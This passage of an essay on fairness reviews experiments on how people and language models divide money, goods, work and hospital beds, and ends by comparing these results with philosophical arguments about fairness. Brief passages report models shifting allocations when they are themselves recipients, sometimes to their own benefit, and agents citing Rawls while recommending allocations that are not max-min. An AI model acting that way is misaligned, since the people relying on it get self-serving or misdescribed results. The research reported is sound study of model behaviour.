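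Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people held each of three views. Egalitarians split the money equally whether it came from luck or merit. Libertarians, as the study defines them, leave the earnings alone in both cases. Meritocrats split lottery winnings equally but give more to the more productive worker when earnings depend on merit. Meritocrats made up 37.5 per cent of Americans and 42.5 per cent of Norwegians. The countries differed mainly in that the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians.

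Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers estimated the share of meritocrats by subtracting one group's result from another's. If 60 per cent of one group gave more to the productive worker and 20 per cent of the other gave more to the lottery winner, for example, the estimate would be 40 per cent.

These meritocrats might not support the meritocratic index used for solar groups. In the experiment, the more productive worker initially received all 6 dollars, even if they had produced only slightly more. A spectator who changed the split to 4 and 2 dollars counted as favouring merit, but that split could still be far from proportional to output.

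Overall, spectators accepted about as much inequality when redistribution was costly as when it was free. In the costly version, an equal split left each worker with 2 dollars and reduced the total by a third. The Berlin students seemed more concerned about the total, but they studied economics and faced a higher price. Giving the poorest person one more mark cost somebody else 3 or 4 marks in Berlin, whereas giving the lottery's loser a dollar cost the winner 2 dollars.

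On average, Americans left inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24, on a scale where 0 means equal pay and 1 means that one worker gets everything. Almås and colleagues treat this measure as a Gini coefficient and note that the gap between the countries is strikingly similar to the gap in their actual income inequality. However, the resemblance depends on which of the coefficient's two versions they use. The other version would halve both figures, because each describes only two workers, but would barely change the coefficient for a whole country.

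The same team and Erik Sørensen later extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), they found that the meritocratic view was most common in Western countries, and that the other two views had substantial support in many countries. They also found that, as in the earlier study, the source of inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of redistribution did.

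People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a summary of the version published in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* places Norway and China at opposite ends of the comparison. *Attitudes to inequality*, an earlier report by the same researchers (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), found that richer people within a country tended to be more meritocratic.

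People's support for redistribution depends on both what they consider fair and what they believe causes inequality. Two meritocrats can disagree about taxing a fortune if one attributes it to work and the other to luck. Almås and colleagues found that people across the world believe luck contributes more than merit to inequality. That belief gives meritocrats a reason to support redistribution, but it doesn't give one to people who consider lucky gains fair.

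### Language models dividing goods

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares the choices of four models with those of people. It uses ten problems from a 2007 study of human participants by the economists Herreiner and Puppe. Each problem involved dividing a few goods, and sometimes a little money, among people who valued the goods differently. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest division, 100 times for each problem.

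An example with three goods illustrates the possible conflicts. The goods are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another.

| Aim | First person's benefit | Second person's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Largest minimum | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Equality | 35 | 35 | 70 |

The equal division discards one good, and both people would be better off under the max-min division. Human participants still often preferred equality, even when it was wasteful. One of the ten problems had a single perfectly equal division, which 32.6 per cent of people chose. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

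Money can make equality much less wasteful. In another problem, three people could each receive one good, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them respectively, and there were 5 units of money to share. Giving all the money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. This is also the max-min division, and its total of 135 is only 5 below the largest possible. 55.1 per cent of people gave this answer, as did GPT-4o in 8 per cent of its attempts and Gemini in 2 per cent. Claude and Llama never did.

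The division that gives everyone 45 is not envy-free, because the third person would value the first person's good at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy but makes the benefits unequal, at 45, 40 and 50. Only 12.7 per cent of people chose that division. Across the ten problems, the models produced envy-free divisions much more often than equal ones.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five divisions, taken mainly from the most common human answers. GPT-4o selected the perfectly equal division more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude selected it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini still selected it in less than 2 per cent of its answers and Llama in less than 1 per cent.

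GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have had trouble finding equal divisions rather than preferred unequal ones. Their explanations support this, since the models often handed out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality, and made errors when comparing values. Even when the prompt told them to care about equality, GPT-4o produced an equal division only about 17 per cent of the time, and the others did worse. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably find equal divisions more easily, though that would not determine which division they chose.

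Smaller changes in wording also affected the models' answers, including changing the order of the people or goods and telling the models how many humans had chosen each option. Making a model one of the recipients changed its answers too, which sometimes benefited the model and sometimes left it worse off. Human participants' answers did not change significantly when they were among the recipients.

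### Language models handing out work

In the October 2025 benchmark *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models the longer task of assigning a series of questions to twelve smaller language models of varying ability. The 20 models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, two versions of GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro), DeepSeek (R1 and two versions of V3), Alibaba (two versions of Qwen3), Moonshot (Kimi K2), Tencent (Hunyuan-TurboS), xAI (Grok 4) and Zhipu (GLM-4.5).

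The benchmark treats each question as a job opportunity, so a recipient's benefit is the number of questions it receives. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of those numbers, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The overall score is equality times the return, so an allocator that does very badly on either should score poorly.

Shi and colleagues also tested simple rules that make the assignments without a language model. The table compares three of them with the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

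| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the recipients with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The first rule is a form of max-min fairness because it always increases the lowest question count. It outscored all 20 models, and random assignment outscored 15 of them. But another simple rule, which chose among the six recipients with the best returns, scored 17.0, below every model.

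Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency. Every model did spread the work less equally than random assignment, but a good utilitarian would also have achieved a high return. The models' returns ranged from 35 to 69, compared with 122 for the rule that favoured the best performers, so their divisions lost a lot of equality for a small part of the available gain. Grok 4's division was less equal than the max-min rule's, and its return was lower.

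One reason was that some models relied too much on the ability ratings they received at the start and too little on later results. The models were also at a disadvantage because they were given only the three most recent rounds, while the rules used running totals. A model with a full record might have assigned the work better.

The score is a doubtful guide to balance. The rule that favoured the best performers had by far the lowest equality in the table, but it still scored higher than every model because its return was so high. Since the score multiplies return by equality, it drops only when equality falls by a larger factor than return rises.

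Instructions changed the models' behaviour here too. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In tests on ten models, threatening penalties for inequality or promising rewards for equality raised equality by an average of 0.08 and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose by 0.23 under threats, and its return fell by almost 18 points. Appeals to moral principles had smaller effects.

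Naming a moral theory may not be enough to make a model follow it. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5 negotiate over scarce hospital resources. In a typical case, five of eight patients needed intensive care, but there were only three beds. One agent received documents on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's. The other received either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater medical need.

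After three rounds of debate, the guided agents had partly moderated the biased ones, and the joint result could be fairer than either agent's own proposal. But the guided agents did not consistently follow the theory they had been given. A hospital that wanted a max-min allocation would have to check that the proposed allocation was max-min, because an agent can cite Rawls while recommending a different one.

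### From popular choices to the right measure

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that experiments could help settle what is fair. They argued that if people from different backgrounds reason impartially and agree on a rule, their agreement gives the rule a moral claim. To support this, they showed that Polish and North American students differed in many attitudes but chose similar rules.

The worldwide results are a serious problem for this argument. The spectators were also impartial, because they gained nothing from either decision, but Norwegians and Chinese people disagreed about whether a lottery winner should keep the money. If impartial agreement within a group were enough to determine the right answer, that answer would depend on the country. Frohlich and Oppenheimer could reply that the spectators did not have to imagine themselves in the loser's place or defend their choice to others.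 But their own participants were students at four universities, whose upbringing could also have influenced their choices behind the veil.

Almost no group of students agreed on max-min when a floor was available. Their votes are evidence against the factual claim that people would readily agree on max-min if they did not know their own positions. The votes do not refute Rawls or Harsanyi, who were arguing about what rational people should choose.

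Evidence about what people accept helps those who run shared systems. Fehr and Wu (2026) note that even if only some people care about fairness, their concern can change how markets and organisations perform, for example when workers reduce their effort after a pay cut they consider unfair. A solar group might lose members if it adopts a rule they resent, however strong the philosophical case for it. The group can find out which rules its members accept by offering them several, including one with a guaranteed minimum, and explaining what caused the differences between members.

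A language model's choice is weaker evidence, because it can depend on the order of the options or the permitted length of the answer. Matching human choices is not a sufficient test, because a model that chose (45, 65) over (35, 35) would differ from many people but leave both recipients better off. Anyone using a model to divide a resource should therefore specify the measure and calculate the result instead of asking for the fairest division.
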